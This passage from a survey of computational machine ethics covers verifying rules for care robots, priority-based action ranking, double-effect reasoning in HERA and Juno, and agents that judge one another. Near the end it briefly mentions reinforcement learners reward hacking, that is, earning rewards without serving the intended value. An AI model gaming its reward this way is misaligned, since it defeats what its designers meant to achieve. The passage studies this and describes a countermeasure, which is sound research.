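R2 and R3 are simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a person falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call. R3 then bars the call from minute 0 to minute 4, while R2 requires a call within two minutes after the smoke alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall, the whole period for the required call lies inside the ban, so no action satisfies both rules. If it sounds at minute 3, the robot can obey both rules only by calling after minute 4 and by minute 5.

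In their prose, Calinescu and colleagues describe a three-minute ban and a conflict for alarms up to three minutes after the fall. Their table of rules has a four-minute ban, which gives the two-minute window. A three-minute ban would give a one-minute window.

The result for an alarm at exactly minute 2 depends on the method. Feng and colleagues include both ends of a time limit, so this case is a conflict. In the process translation, the ban ends with the fourth tick and the robot can call before the fifth, so there is no conflict.

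The alarm can also come before the fall. R2 gives the robot two minutes to call, so it may not have called yet when the person falls and refuses help. The ban then covers the rest of the two minutes, and the robot can no longer follow both R2 and the ban. It could have avoided this by calling immediately.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. The stakeholders could instead keep the four minutes and make an explicit exception for fire, which would have to remain active for as long as the ban does. Another "unless" clause in R3 would not be enough, because the process translation checks such conditions only once, at the moment of the fall. If the alarm sounded a minute later, the ban would stay in force. Calinescu and colleagues include something like this lasting exception in the running robot, where a smoke alarm overrides the guardrail that enforces R3.

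The table shows when the robot may make a call that satisfies R2, if it has not called before the fall.

| Smoke alarm | Original 4-minute ban | 1-minute ban | 4-minute ban, fire checked only at the fall | 4-minute ban, lifted by any smoke alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1½ minutes before the fall | Never in time | Never in time | At once | At once |
| ½ minute before the fall | Never in time | After minute 1, by minute 1½ | At once | At once |
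| 1½ minutes after the fall | Never in time | At once | Never in time | At once |
| 3 minutes after the fall | After minute 4, by minute 5 | At once | After minute 4, by minute 5 | At once |

Either shortening the ban or keeping the exception active removes the conflict whenever the alarm comes after the fall. The shorter ban still fails if the alarm came before the fall and the robot had already gone a minute or more without calling.

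The two repairs differ most when there is no fire. A refusal then stops the robot from calling for one minute under the shorter ban, but for four minutes under the ban with a fire exception. In a fire, the exception lets the robot call immediately, while the shorter ban can make it wait for up to a minute. A checker can confirm that a repair works, but people have to make the ethical decision about how long a refusal should count.

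R3 is also over-restrictive because it stops the robot from helping an unconscious person. The whole-set check finds this problem once someone lists helping unresponsive people as one of the robot's purposes. Comparing R3 with R2 would not reveal it, since the problem arises without any smoke alarm. In the repaired rule, the ban applies only if the person is responsive. The robot then needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting an answer, so the group has to return to the first stage.

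### What the checks have found

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on the rules of nine systems, including ALMI, a triage assistant for emergency departments and a drone that looks for tree diseases. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, had helped write the 233 rules, and the teams had already reviewed them by hand. The tool took 20 to 46 seconds per system on a laptop. It found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency that the rule writers accepted as real. The total is 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The writers rejected six more reports of insufficiency because their own descriptions of the feared behaviour had been too broad.

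The conflicts would have been hard to spot by eye because each involved two or three rules and arose only for certain values of two or three of the 20 to 33 measures. The writers usually fixed faults by adding a rule (60% of changes) or refining one (23%). Computing time was very short compared with the roughly 140 hours that people spent developing, collecting and evaluating the nine cases. The study had no control group, and the rule writers were among its co-authors, though they did not help build the tool. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a version with a better interface and clearer diagnoses, which its developers tried with four stakeholders from different fields.

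The tool found no vacuous conflicts in the nine sets, but it had no information about what the events meant. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give the example of two rules for a low battery, one that mutes notifications and one that sends the user a warning. The checker misses this clash because it treats the two actions as unrelated symbols. The researchers asked a language model, GPT-4, for relations between the events and measures in the same nine rule sets, such as "these two cannot happen together". A program removed suggestions that contradicted one another, and the rule writers voted on the remaining 103 and accepted 53.

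With those relations added, LEGOS-SLEEC found 13 new faults: seven redundancies and six vacuous conflicts, which are rules that the agent could never trigger without a violation. The earlier result had therefore been wrong about those six rules. The model's accuracy varied widely, from 19 of 27 suggestions accepted by the writers for the forest drone to only 6 of 25 for a car that gives way to emergency vehicles. Current models would probably do better, but a false relation can still lead LEGOS-SLEEC to report a conflict that does not exist, so it remains useful to review the suggestions. The review took between 4 and 30 minutes per rule set.

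The same study suggests that a thorough set of rules soon becomes too large to check by hand. A lawyer and a doctor worked systematically through the capabilities of a robot for people with dementia and wrote 57 rules. They checked these by hand, but the tool later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist wrote rules for a health app without guidance. Their 19 rules had no conflicts or redundancies but covered fewer of the app's capabilities. The groups then swapped systems and used the automated checks. They finished with 28 and 26 rules and no remaining faults, but took at least twice as long as the systematic group had. The comparison is only suggestive because each condition involved different people and systems.

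### Repairing the rules

Feng and colleagues recommend repairing conflicts first, because a conflict distorts the other tests. Suppose one rule requires B whenever A happens and another forbids B whenever A happens. Then A cannot happen in any run that obeys both rules. Any other rule about what to do after A looks redundant, and any feared behaviour involving A looks impossible. A rule set with a serious conflict can therefore pass the test for insufficiency and appear safer than it is.

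FDR reports a conflict as a bare list of events and clock ticks, which most ethicists and lawyers would struggle to interpret. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Yaman and Calinescu (2025) pass this list to a language model, along with the rules and a description of the system. The model explains the conflict in plain English and suggests two repairs.

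Kleijwegt and colleagues tested the tool on two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology, who had 25 minutes to repair four faulty rules. Without the model, each group repaired two. With it, each repaired all four, one group in 12½ minutes and the other in 25. Both groups used the model in their first task but not in their second, which had a different rule set, so practice cannot explain the improvement, although tiredness might. Participants found the explanations helpful but ran into some syntax errors. The researchers counted a task as complete when the rule set had no conflicts left. A group could also remove a conflict by deleting an inconvenient rule, so the result does not show whether the repairs were ethically sound.

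### How hard the search can become

For rules without time limits, Troquard and colleagues work out how much computation a check may need. When they compile a rule into plain conditionals, each conditional repeats the conditions that came before it, so the compiled text grows at most with the square of the original length, which is easily manageable. The three conditionals for the curtains rule contain eight conditions in total, and a rule with ten exceptions would become eleven conditionals with 76 conditions.

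Reasoning with the compiled rules can be much harder. Deciding whether a duty follows from them remains coNP-complete even when every condition and duty is a single statement or its negation. To prove this, Troquard and colleagues use the rule "if not a, then c, unless b", which is equivalent to a ∨ b ∨ c. Deciding whether a list of formulas of this kind can all be true together is 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A rule set can express any such list, so checking it can be just as hard. Rules with only negated conditions and positive duties are easier because they compile into a simpler kind of formula.

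The programmer also has to add constraints to the compiled form before it can reveal conflicts. Troquard and colleagues use one symbol for a duty to open the curtains and a separate one for a duty not to open them. A solver accepts both duties together unless the programmer adds that they exclude each other. With a similar addition for emergency calls, R2 and R3 would conflict whenever a refusal and a smoke alarm occurred together. Because this encoding leaves out the time limits, they would conflict even for the alarm at minute 3, which the robot can handle by waiting.

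## Computing a moral verdict on a single scenario

People don't always want to remove a conflict between rules by rewriting the rules. They may want an agent to tell the truth and to protect life, without listing in advance every case in which one rule should give way to the other. When the two clash, the agent needs a procedure that takes the scenario and returns a verdict. Some procedures count broken rules, some trace causes and intentions, and some run a whole ethical theory as a program. An old philosophical case is useful for comparing them. An attacker asks where someone is hiding, and a lie would probably save that person's life.

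### Ranking actions by the rules they break

Drechsler and Plump start from a list of candidate actions, each with yes-or-no labels such as "endangers human life" or "deliberate lie". For each ethical property Pᵢ, vᵢ(a) is 1 if action a violates the property and 0 if it does not. Their engine adds up the violations at each priority level Π:

V_Π(a) = Σ vᵢ(a), over all properties Pᵢ with priority Π

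To compare two actions, the engine starts at the highest level and moves down until the counts differ. The action with fewer violations at that level wins, and nothing below it matters. In the attacker case, the labels are:

| Property | Priority | Tell the truth | Give false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of life | 100 | Violated | Satisfied |
| Truthfulness | 50 | Satisfied | Violated |

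The lie has a count of 0 at level 100 and the alternative has a count of 1, so the engine ranks the lie higher. The exception comes from the ranking alone, and the output can still record the lie as a violation of truthfulness. But the engine only ranks the actions it receives. If the agent could refuse to answer without endangering anyone, refusal would break neither rule and would rank above the lie, but only if the planner had listed it.

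The engine rejects an action that violates a strict ("hard") property whenever some alternative violates no hard property. Hard properties outrank all properties not marked as hard, whatever their numbers. In Drechsler and Plump's example, a discriminatory action that avoids a minor inconvenience loses to a fair action that causes it. In their sample list, however, non-discrimination is hard and protection of life is not, so the engine would also reject a discriminatory action that saves a life if the alternative was a fair one that endangers it.

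Two actions tie when their counts are equal at every level. Some ties reflect a real moral balance, but others arise because the labels are too coarse. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. "Endangers human life" is true of both options, so each has one violation at level 100. If nothing else separates them, the engine reports a tie between one death and five. A designer could add a property about the number of deaths, but would have to foresee the need for it.

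### The trouble with strict priorities

Because the engine compares violations from the highest priority down, one small violation at a high level outweighs any number of violations below it. Suppose a care robot can settle a minor matter in two ways. The first is to override a trivial preference of the user, which violates autonomy (priority 70). The second is to manipulate the user, tell a lie, reveal private information and break a promise, which violates four properties with priorities from 60 down to 30. The engine chooses the second option because it has no violations at level 70, while the first has one. The engine also ignores the size of a violation, so a risk of death just high enough to be labelled as one outweighs a certain serious injury.

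Adding up the priorities would not solve this. Drechsler and Plump warn that the numbers only give an order, so 100 is not twice as valuable as 50. If an engineer summed them anyway, a lie, a disclosure and a broken promise would total 120 and count as worse than endangering a life, which has priority 100. To allow sensible trade-offs, someone would have to decide how many lies are as bad as endangering one life.

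Drechsler and Plump concede that a total order may be too rigid and suggest thresholds, priorities that vary with context, or a partial order. A partial order would leave some pairs of actions unranked, so the checker would return "undecided" more often. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses degrees instead of yes-or-no labels, for example to rate the risk when a patient refuses medicine.

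Two rankings that both put the worst violation first can still give opposite verdicts. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis compares two plans by the worst concern that each violates and the other doesn't. If these are equally bad, she prefers the plan that violates fewer concerns overall. Suppose that damaging Ana's property and damaging Ben's are equally bad, and that both are worse than lying, which is worse than rudeness or lateness. One plan damages Ana's property and involves a lie. The other damages Ben's property and makes the agent rude and late. Dennis's rule favours the first plan because it violates two concerns rather than three. Drechsler and Plump's engine favours the second because it avoids the lie.

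Strict priorities still have advantages. Anyone can see which rule decided a case, and no number of small benefits can outweigh a danger to life. They also require very little computation. Ten actions and eight properties need only 80 label checks before the comparison, although people or other software must supply the labels.

### Causes, means and side effects

Counting violations ignores how an action brings about its effects, which many people consider morally important. The principle of double effect sometimes permits causing serious harm as an unintended side effect of a good result, even when causing the same harm as a means to that result would be wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*).

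HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that can test for this difference. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a scenario as a causal model. With the background facts that later versions include, the input consists of:

- actions that the agent can take;
- background facts, such as a fire;
- consequences, each of which is true or false;
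- mechanisms, which are formulas that determine when each consequence is true, with no circular dependencies;
- utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad things are;
- intentions, which link each action to the consequences it is meant to produce.

HERA uses a but-for test of causation. Something true, x, is a but-for cause of something else that is true, y, if y becomes false when the program forces x to be false and leaves the other mechanisms alone. In symbols, this is x ⇝ y. The program then permits an action under the principle of double effect if it meets five conditions:

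1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. No intended consequence is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of the action's consequences add up to more than zero.

Lindner and colleagues apply these conditions to a care robot that is trying to get an unmotivated man, Mr. Smith, to exercise. The robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. His false belief (−1) motivates him to exercise, and he becomes healthy (+5). The robot intends only his health, and the total is +4, so four of the conditions hold. But if the program removes the false belief, Mr. Smith is no longer motivated, doesn't exercise and doesn't become healthy. The false belief is therefore a bad means to a good end, so the fourth condition forbids the lie. The utilitarian principle in the same library permits the lie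 because lying has the better total. When principles disagree, Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot could hesitate and ask people what they think.

The lie to the attacker has the same structure. The attacker's false belief is the means of saving the victim, so if a modeller gives false beliefs a negative utility, the principle of double effect forbids the lie that Drechsler and Plump's engine prefers.

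The but-for test can also miss a cause. In another case, an overloaded boat will sink with everyone on board unless the crew throws the heaviest passenger into the sea. He would drown either way, so setting "throw him" to false does not save him. The test therefore does not count the throw as a cause of his death, and the principle of double effect permits it. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has developed more elaborate definitions of causation for difficult cases, but HERA does not use them here.

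### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher used the principle of double effect in Juno, their group's reimplementation of HERA, to control a smart home. If there was a fire at night, they wanted the house to turn on the lights and get people out. The mechanisms, including a link from fire to danger that appears in Dennis's slides but not in the simplified version in the paper, are:

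```
lights_on          := turn_lights_on
people_can_see     := lights_on or daylight
people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
danger_in_house    := fire
people_are_safe    := people_leave_house or not danger_in_house
```

Having the lights on costs 1, because it uses resources, and people being safe is worth 10. At night, the house has three ways to act:

| Action | What happens | Total utility | Why double effect forbids it |
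|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the lights | People can see but stay in the house | −1 | It does more harm than good |
| Attempt an evacuation | Nobody can see the way out | 0 | It does no good |
| Do both | People leave and are safe | −1 + 10 = 9 | A bad effect is a means to safety |

The program tests the third plan by forcing "lights on" to be false. People then cannot see, so they do not leave and are not safe. Having the lights on is therefore a but-for cause of safety. It also has a utility of -1, and the fourth condition forbids using anything with negative utility as a means, so the house rejects the plan and leaves everyone in the fire.

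Dennis and Fisher admit that they had not fully understood this condition when they built the model. Each mechanism and number looks sensible, and they think many people would have approved the model without noticing the problem. They found it when they tried to verify that the house would always evacuate in a fire.

They attribute the failure to the fourth condition, but in their printed model the plan violates two others as well. The model lists "lights on" as an intended consequence of turning on the lights and gives it a negative utility, which the second condition forbids. The other intended consequence, that people leave the house, has no listed utility. If that utility is zero, the plan has no good intended consequence and also violates the third condition.

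A better list of intentions would solve both problems. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues found in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* that users had difficulty specifying the goals of each action. Juno can instead infer an action's goals by selecting the consequences that the action causes and that are also overall goals of the system. If safety is the overall goal, then safety, which has a value of 10, counts as a goal of the evacuation plan, and only the fourth condition still forbids the plan.

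### Correcting the model or fitting it to the answer

The team that first presented Juno could not agree on how to resolve the case. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. The modeller would add a new line, electricity_consumed := lights_on, move the −1 there and make the lights neutral. If the program forces "electricity consumed" to be false, the lights stay on and people still get out. The electricity use is then a side effect, the total is still 9, and the fourth condition is met. An example in the earlier paper by Dennis and colleagues already assigns the negative value to electricity.

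This can reasonably be called a correction, because the original model used one symbol for both the light, which is a useful means to the evacuation, and the unwelcome waste of electricity. People object to the waste, not to the light, and the evacuation would work just as well if the lamps ran on free power.

However, no fact about the house has changed, and Dennis and Fisher looked for a repair because they already knew which verdict they wanted. The same move would excuse the robot that lied to Mr. Smith. If a modeller made his false belief neutral and assigned the −1 to a later loss of trust, the lie would satisfy all five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a related difficulty, the "problem of closeness", among the criticisms of double effect. If agents may describe their means narrowly enough, they can classify almost any harm as a side effect.

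The repair seems justified for electricity because the reason for it applies whether or not there is a fire. A modeller who adopts the repair should write that reason down and apply it to the other cases too, including those where the modeller liked the old verdict.

This would not fix the fuller model in Dennis's slides, which gives leaving the house a value of −1, presumably because it is inconvenient. Leaving is a means to safety, so double effect would forbid an evacuation even in daylight, wherever the modeller put the lights' negative value. The slides also give being able to see a value of 2 in some contexts. Since the lights have a value of −1 and are the means of seeing, the house could not turn on a lamp for someone in the evening.

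These results suggest that the fourth condition should take into account how serious a harm is. As HERA applies it, a harm of 1 blocks a gain of 10 or of 10 million. The philosophical principle usually concerns serious harms, such as a death. A modeller could therefore exempt trivial harms from the fourth condition and still count them in the fifth. That would permit the evacuation in every version of the model where safety is the intended consequence, but people would have to decide which harms are trivial, and whether a false belief is one of them.

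### Uncertain values and longer plans

A robot may be unsure what people value, and therefore which utilities to use. Lindner and colleagues give it several causal models, each with a probability. In a deliberately absurd example, a robot does not know whether it should kill three people or bake them a cake. It starts with four models, one for each combination of cakes and deaths being good or bad, and gives each a probability of 0.25. It expects people to praise good things with probability 0.8 and other things with probability 0.2, with these probabilities reversed for disapproval. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, its confidence that a utilitarian would permit baking rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and its confidence that a utilitarian would permit killing falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The robot learns only the utilities this way, so people still have to write the mechanisms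 and intentions by hand.

A checker may have to judge several actions together. In the evacuation example, turning on the lights has no benefit unless the house also tries to evacuate. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, point out that a utilitarian who judged each step alone would forbid any step that temporarily lowers utility, even if a much larger gain depended on it. They instead judge the plan by the total utility of its final state.

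Other principles need a more complicated test. Under their do-no-harm principle, a plan is acceptable only if every harm in its final state would still occur no matter which of the plan's actions were removed. Testing every combination of removals for a 20-step plan would mean examining about a million shortened plans. Their principle based on Asimov's first law forbids a plan if some alternative would have prevented even one of its harms. In the trolley problem, diverting the trolley kills someone who would otherwise live, while doing nothing kills five people whom the agent could have saved. The principle forbids both options, so the agent has no permissible plan.

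### Ethical theories as interchangeable programs

A utilitarian program needs a theory of what makes an outcome good before it can rank outcomes. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) separates this theory from the rules for judging actions. Its answer set program has four modules. An action model works out what happens after each action, and a causal model records which events led to which. A model of the Good then assigns values to events, and a model of the Right uses the results to permit or forbid actions. A user can replace one module and keep the others.

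The causal module follows chains of events instead of using the but-for test. An event causes the conditions it brings about, and those conditions cause the events that require them. By this definition, throwing the passenger off the overloaded boat causes his death, even though he would have drowned anyway.

The test case is a doctor who must choose one of three experimental treatments. These are the results for every 100 patients:

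| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

With Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who died. Berreby and colleagues ran eight theories of the Right, first defining the Good as helpfulness and then as respect for the right to life. The table lists the treatments each theory permits.

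| Theory of the Right | Good as helpfulness | Good as respect for the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid actions with only bad effects | All | All |
| Choose the least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Forbid actions whose costs exceed their benefits | Beta, Gamma | All |
| Act utilitarianism (choose the best total) | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism (judge the general rule) | All | All |
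| Forbid killing | None | None |
| Kant's ban on using people merely as means | None | None |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

Act utilitarianism switches from the treatment that kills the most patients to the one that kills the fewest when the module for rights replaces the one for helpfulness, although the utilitarian rule has not changed. Under helpfulness, a cure counts as +1, a death as −1 and an unchanged patient as 0, so the totals for the three treatments are −5, 5 and 20. The module for rights counts any event that involves people and does not violate the right as good, so an unchanged patient is worth as much as a cured one, and the totals become 60, 50 and 40.

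Double effect forbids Gamma under both theories because the deaths are a means to the cures. It forbids Alpha only under helpfulness, where the total is negative. Rule utilitarianism permits all three because they fall under a single rule, "give uncertain cures", whose benefits outweigh its harms overall.

Two of the theories forbid every treatment, and the program has no option of withholding treatment, so it finds no permissible action. The Kantian encoding would be too strict even if no one died. It forbids any action with a consequence that involves people and is not one of the action's aims. It would therefore forbid giving a harmless drug that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged, because leaving that patient unchanged was not an aim. Kant's principle does not imply this. Berreby and colleagues say that their translation of these theories into logic is just one of many possible.

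Small errors can also change a verdict without any warning in the results. In the printed program, the rule for double effect refers to the cost-benefit test as "benefitsCosts", but the test is named "benCosts". Because no rule defines "benefitsCosts", the solver treats it as false, so anyone who ran the rules as printed would find that double effect permits Alpha under helpfulness, contrary to the published table.

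### Lies and other speech acts

Jean-Paul Sartre's 1939 story *The Wall* is a harder version of the attacker case. During the Spanish Civil War, Falangist soldiers ask a prisoner, Pablo, where his comrade Ramon is hiding. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version in which Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. Pablo first says, falsely, that Ramon is in Madrid. When the soldiers press him, he names the cemetery, intending this as another lie, but Ramon is there, and the soldiers find and kill him.

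The input to the answer set program includes two sets of facts, one for what Pablo believes and one for what is true. The program applies the same causal rules to both sets to derive the expected and actual consequences of each answer. It also classifies each answer as honest if Pablo believes it and true if it matches the facts. The Madrid answer is dishonest and false, which makes it an "objective lie". The cemetery answer is an "erroneous lie" because it is dishonest but happens to be true.

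The theories come from a dispute in the 1790s between Immanuel Kant, who held that the duty to be honest has no exceptions, and Benjamin Constant, who thought that a murderer has no right to the truth. Icard and colleagues call Constant's position "principialism" and formalise two versions of it. They also distinguish consequentialism based on expected outcomes from consequentialism based on actual ones.

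| Theory | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontologism (Kant) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Both answers are dishonest |
| Principialism, first version | Permitted | Permitted | The questioners are murderers |
| Principialism, second version | Permitted | Permitted | Pablo expects honesty to have worse results |
| Consequentialism, expected outcomes | Permitted | Permitted | Pablo expects both lies to protect Ramon |
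| Consequentialism, actual outcomes | Permitted | Forbidden | The second lie leads to Ramon's death |

These verdicts assess each answer separately and assume that Pablo has no better alternative. The program compares complete decisions, which can include staying silent or trying to escape, and this changes some results. Expected-outcome consequentialism then permits only the Madrid lie combined with an escape while the soldiers are away searching, since this is the only decision that Pablo thinks will harm nobody. Deontologism forbids enabling a killing as well as lying, so it also rules out the honest answer, which Pablo expects to get Ramon killed. Silence breaks neither rule, and without it Pablo would have no permissible option under deontologism.

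The actual-outcome version can evaluate a decision only in hindsight. If Pablo had honestly named the family's house, the soldiers would have searched it and found nobody, so by actual results the honest answer is better than the cemetery lie. Drechsler and Plump's engine would rank the lie above the honest answer if its labels were based on Pablo's beliefs. If they were based on the facts, it would rank the honest answer higher, because that answer endangers nobody and is not a lie.

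Icard and colleagues also tried two variants of the story, changing facts but no rules. In the first, the soldiers find the Madrid story credible. Icard and colleagues report that expected-outcome consequentialism then singles out the Madrid lie, but it already did so in the original case, because Pablo already believed the soldiers would find the story credible. By the printed rules, the new fact should instead affect the verdict based on actual outcomes, because Pablo can now really escape while the soldiers search Madrid, so this plan harms nobody.

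In the second variant, the questioner is a good friend of Pablo's who is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. The first version of principialism now forbids Pablo to say "the cemetery", while the second still permits it. The verdicts differ because the label "murderer" has been deleted. The friend would still kill Ramon if he found him, and on Constant's view the lie is defensible because someone with murderous intent has no right to the truth. The label doesn't capture that intent, so the rules would need a statement about what the questioner intends to do.

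The classification of lies has a similar weakness. The program treats Pablo as disbelieving anything missing from his beliefs. If he had no idea where Ramon was and guessed, the program would classify his answer as dishonest, and the Kantian rule would forbid it as a lie. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent a speaker who neither believes nor disbelieves what he says.

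## Judging other agents and groups of agents

The program that judged Pablo had both his beliefs and the facts. An agent that judges another agent usually has less information. It may see only that the other agent handed over some money, and it has to fill in the rest from its own beliefs. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) says that even an agent with sound ethics needs to make such judgments, because nobody can guarantee that the agents it works with share its values or consider ethics at all.

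### The ethical judgment process

*Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) presents one process that an agent can use both to choose its own actions and to judge what others have done. The process builds on the belief-desire-intention model and has four stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Assesses the state of the world | Beliefs B and desires D |
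| Evaluation | Compares the conditions and consequences of each action with B and D | Desirable actions A_d and possible actions A_c |
| Goodness | Applies its moral values and moral rules | Moral actions A_m |
| Rightness | Applies its ethical principles in order of preference | Rightful actions A_r |

The goodness stage uses two kinds of statement. A value support links an action in some situation to a moral value. For example, giving to a poor agent counts as generous. A moral rule attaches a valuation, such as "moral" or "immoral", to an action or a value. An action can be moral even if the agent doesn't want to do it or can't, so A_m may contain actions that are missing from A_d and A_c.

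In the rightness stage, the agent checks each action against each ethical principle. Cointe and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the attacker case in which the killer also threatens the person he questions. In their table, refusing to answer satisfies both the principle of double effect and a principle against breaking any moral rule. Telling the truth satisfies only double effect, and lying satisfies neither, so refusal ranks highest. Refusing and telling the truth would tie if the agent consulted only double effect, its top-ranked principle.

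To judge someone else, an agent runs the same process and looks for the observed action in the results. The behaviour is moral if the action is in A_m and rightful if it is in A_r. The verdict depends on whose information goes in:

- *Blind judgment* uses only the judge's own beliefs, desires, rules and principles. All the judge has from the other agent is its behaviour.
- *Partially informed judgment* replaces some of these with the other agent's. A judge that borrows the other agent's moral rules can, for example, assess a doctor by the medical code.
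- *Fully informed judgment* replaces all of them, so the judge reproduces the other agent's whole process.

### Robin Hood judges Little John

Cointe and colleagues wrote an answer set program in which Robin Hood believes that Paul is the only poor agent. Robin wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich, and under one of his moral rules it is moral to be generous to the poor. His favourite principle requires an action to be possible, desirable and moral, but no action available to him is all three. He doesn't want to give to Paul, although doing so is moral, and no rule makes it moral to court Marian. Giving to Paul is his only rightful action because it alone satisfies his next principle, which appears to put duty first.

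Little John then gives to Peter, whom Robin believes to be rich. Under blind judgment, Robin doesn't find "give to Peter" among his own rightful actions, so he judges Little John unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When the program replaces Robin's beliefs with Little John's, Robin judges him ethical, because the two agree about generosity and disagree only about who needs the money.

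An automated verdict on another agent means little without a record of whose beliefs produced it. In a hospital, one agent might share a patient's file because it has seen a consent form, while a second agent that cannot see the form reports a breach. If the report contains only "unethical", nobody can tell whether to correct the first agent's conduct or the second agent's records.

Robin has just one rightful action, so under blind judgment he would find Little John unethical for doing anything else, including waiting. He would do so even if Little John were too poor to give, because the process is based on Robin's means, not Little John's. A judge could use the moral set A_m as a milder test when another agent merely fails to do what the judge considers best.

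Judging an agent by its own beliefs can also excuse too much. Little John would be cleared even if he never checked whether Peter was poor. Cointe and colleagues leave open how agents obtain one another's beliefs, and if the judge relied on self-reports, an offender could easily escape blame by lying. It would be safer to judge separately whether the action fitted the agent's beliefs and whether those beliefs fitted the evidence available to it. Fully informed judgment also tests only whether an agent follows its own ethics, so Prince John could tax the poor and still pass if his own rules approved of it.

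### From repeated verdicts to trust

In the published program, Robin calls an agent ethical if at least one of its recorded actions matches a rightful action of his own. With a longer record, a single gift to Paul would outweigh any number of thefts. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l'éthique*, replace this with a score. The judge collects the actions that it has seen another agent perform during some period. EC is the set of all these actions, and EC⁺ contains those that conform to the judge's ethics. The score is:

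score = Σ weight(α) over α in EC⁺ ÷ Σ weight(α) over α in EC

Suppose Robin sees Little John make three gifts, which Robin approves of, and commit one theft, which he condemns. With equal weights, the score is 3/4. If the theft has a weight of 3 and each gift a weight of 1, the score falls to 3/6. *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents* (Bonnet, 2023) labels a score below 0.4 "faulty", one between 0.4 and 0.6 "neutral" and a higher one "conformant", so the heavier weight on theft moves Little John from conformant to neutral. Taken literally, the formula counts distinct actions, so a hundred repetitions of one breach would count once. A working system should count each occurrence.

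Averaging can't correct a mistaken belief. If Little John gives to five people whom Robin wrongly believes are rich, Little John scores 0 when judged by Robin's beliefs and 1 when judged by his own. Each new gift makes the score of 0 look better supported.

The judge can restrict the score to particular moral rules, so it might trust an agent on environmental matters but not on honesty. It then decides whether to trust the agent, an action that its own ethics can assess. Bonnet describes a forgiving agent, which considers only recent judgments, and an intransigent one, which trusts only agents whose behaviour it judges ethical. *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* describes how agents in a simulated financial market use this trust to decide whom to cooperate with.

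The market had six assets and made all information public, so judges could see what others traded. The scores settled at levels consistent with the ethical settings the researchers had given the agents. This supports the scoring method where conduct is fully visible, but it doesn't resolve Robin's difficulty, because he could see the gift but not the reasons for it. Agents can also disagree about what a value requires. In Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier's *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, trading shares in a nuclear power company goes against promoting renewable energy but supports the fight against climate change. Both count as environmental values, so two green investors could distrust each other over the same purchase.

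### Judges that train other agents

A judge can also try to improve another agent. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021) use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that bring higher rewards. Their learning agents distribute energy in a simulated local electricity grid, and logic-based judging agents reward each action according to how well it complies with moral values. The learners adapted to the judges' rules, even when the rules changed.

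*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a related framework, AJAR, in which each moral value has a single judge. After an action, every judge receives a description of the new state. The framework combines the judges' assessments into one reward, which the learner uses to update its estimate of how good that action is. Each judge uses a graph of arguments, some of which attack others. According to the ajar software's documentation, the judge keeps the arguments that apply in the situation and defend one another, then turns them into a number, often by comparing how many support each side.

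*Chapter 7 Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the final chapter of Chaput's thesis, describes practical advantages of this division of labour. People who know the domain can write a judge's rules without devising a mathematical reward function. They need only assess the current step, because the learner learns which actions lead to good assessments later. If the learner earns rewards without serving the value behind them (reward hacking), a designer can add an argument that attacks the one the learner is exploiting.

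The results were weaker than Chaput had hoped, especially for the belief-desire-intention judges, whose rules he thinks may have been too naive. Combining the judges' assessments also loses information. If a designer averages the scores for fairness and comfort, an action that scores 0 for fairness and 1 for comfort earns the same reward as one that scores 0.5 for both. The learner then gets no extra reward for choosing the fairer action. In later work, Chaput kept the values separate and let users settle the conflicts.

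### Rules that agents negotiate

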